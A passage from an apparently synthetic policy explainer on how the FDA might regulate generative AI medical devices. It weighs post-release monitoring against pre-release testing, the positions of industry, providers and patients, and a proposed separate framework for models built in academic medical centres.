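All three reviews produce the same amount of evidence, so whether monitoring can replace a pre-release test depends heavily on how many conversations clinicians read. A plan that provides only for "sample-based review" does not specify that number.

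Supporters can reply that delay harms patients too. Suppose that without the tool, patients fail to recognise 20% of emergencies. If everyone follows its advice, even the worse version is an improvement, and withholding it for 250,000 conversations would leave another 250 emergencies unrecognised. But if those patients would otherwise have called a nurse who misses 3% of them, both versions make things worse. Whether a device looks safe enough can therefore depend on what it is compared with. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician.

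The argument about delay is much weaker for updates, because patients already have the old version. If that version misses 5% of emergencies, patients lose only whatever improvement its replacement would have brought while the replacement is held back for testing. The FDA could reasonably accept less evidence for the first release of a tool whose users have no good alternative, and still require a test before each update. That would again depend on pinning, because without it monitoring may be the only check left.

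There are also legal doubts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Under the current quality rules, a design change prompts a maker to verify its device again, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers for the proposed monitoring. If the agency relaxed its review and then found that it couldn't enforce the monitoring, patients would be less protected than they are now.

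The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot's results could be better evidence about the trade-off than opinions are, provided the companies also record the patients their products fail.

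### What the parties want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. These comments are good evidence of what each group wants and can help show what is practical. For instance, a developer knows better than the FDA how long it can keep an old model running. But comments can't show that a proposal is safe, because nobody has to test a claim before submitting it, and most groups would benefit if someone else had to check updates.

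The US Chamber of Commerce has members on several sides of the dispute, including device makers, foundation model developers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. But the Chamber wants clear criteria for placing a device on each scale, and opposes sudden jumps in requirements between similar devices. It also wants the FDA to develop its tests with industry and give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

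Some of these requests would help patients as well as companies. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to a general claim of "competency", and wants those tests to identify where a device doesn't work reliably. A clinic could learn more from that than from one overall score. The Chamber also argues that a device's risk should depend on whether safeguards apply before its output affects a decision, and that it shouldn't count as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA is concerned that patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. For the chat tool, the two views lead to the same result, since no clinician checks the advice before the patient acts on it.

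Some technology companies are open to new rules. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has told the FDA that drift, continuous learning and bias may need additional oversight, as long as the requirements aren't too restrictive. In the 2025 consultation, the device industry argued that existing rules are enough. That argument is easier to defend when the device maker controls its own model.

According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for generative devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Their case is stronger for these devices than for ordinary AI devices, since a hospital can't inspect a foundation model or prevent its developer from changing it. But the device maker depends on the hospital for patients' outcomes, and with a generative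 device it also depends on the model's developer to learn what changed. Making the device maker responsible would achieve little unless the hospital and the developer also had to give it this information.

Patients asked in 2025 to be notified of updates, but a device maker can't tell them about a change that the foundation model's developer hasn't disclosed to it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. If strict rules keep the chat tool off the market, some patients will ask one of these chatbots instead, perhaps one that runs on the same foundation model but has had none of the medical testing.

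British regulators are considering the same questions. US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Streamlining could mean requiring less evidence before release, or it could mean one country accepting the other's assessment. The second would raise the problem of the pneumonia model again, because a benchmark built around American patients is weak evidence of how well a tool interprets what patients in Glasgow say. Using an outside model also makes it harder for a device maker to follow the 2023 principles' advice on reversing a failed change, because the maker can restore the old version only if the model's developer has kept it.

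### Models built in academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argued in a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the government should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts told RAPS that they supported the plan (*Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

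The proposal matters here because a centre that retrains a model on its own patients largely avoids the mismatch between source and target populations. The centre also has its patients' outcomes and can keep the old version, so it can compare the old and new versions without negotiating with a vendor. Owens told MedTech Dive that centres such as her own already do a lot of internal checking. Epic's second sepsis model did well after local training, though it isn't clear how much the training contributed.

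A local model can still be unsafe. A hospital that retrains on its own records is especially exposed to feedback loops. The same hospital would also build the model, test it and decide whether to keep using it. A separate regime would therefore need some outside check, such as requiring the hospital to publish its results for each version and patient group.

The regime would also need a clear boundary. An academic centre may own rural hospitals whose patients contributed almost nothing to the training data, and sending them the new version would recreate the original problem inside one organisation. Congress could limit the lighter rules to sites that supplied data and had enough patients for their own test. Under that limit, small hospitals would benefit little, since few could build a model or test one alone. A centre that built its tool on a commercial foundation model would still depend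 on that model's developer to report changes.
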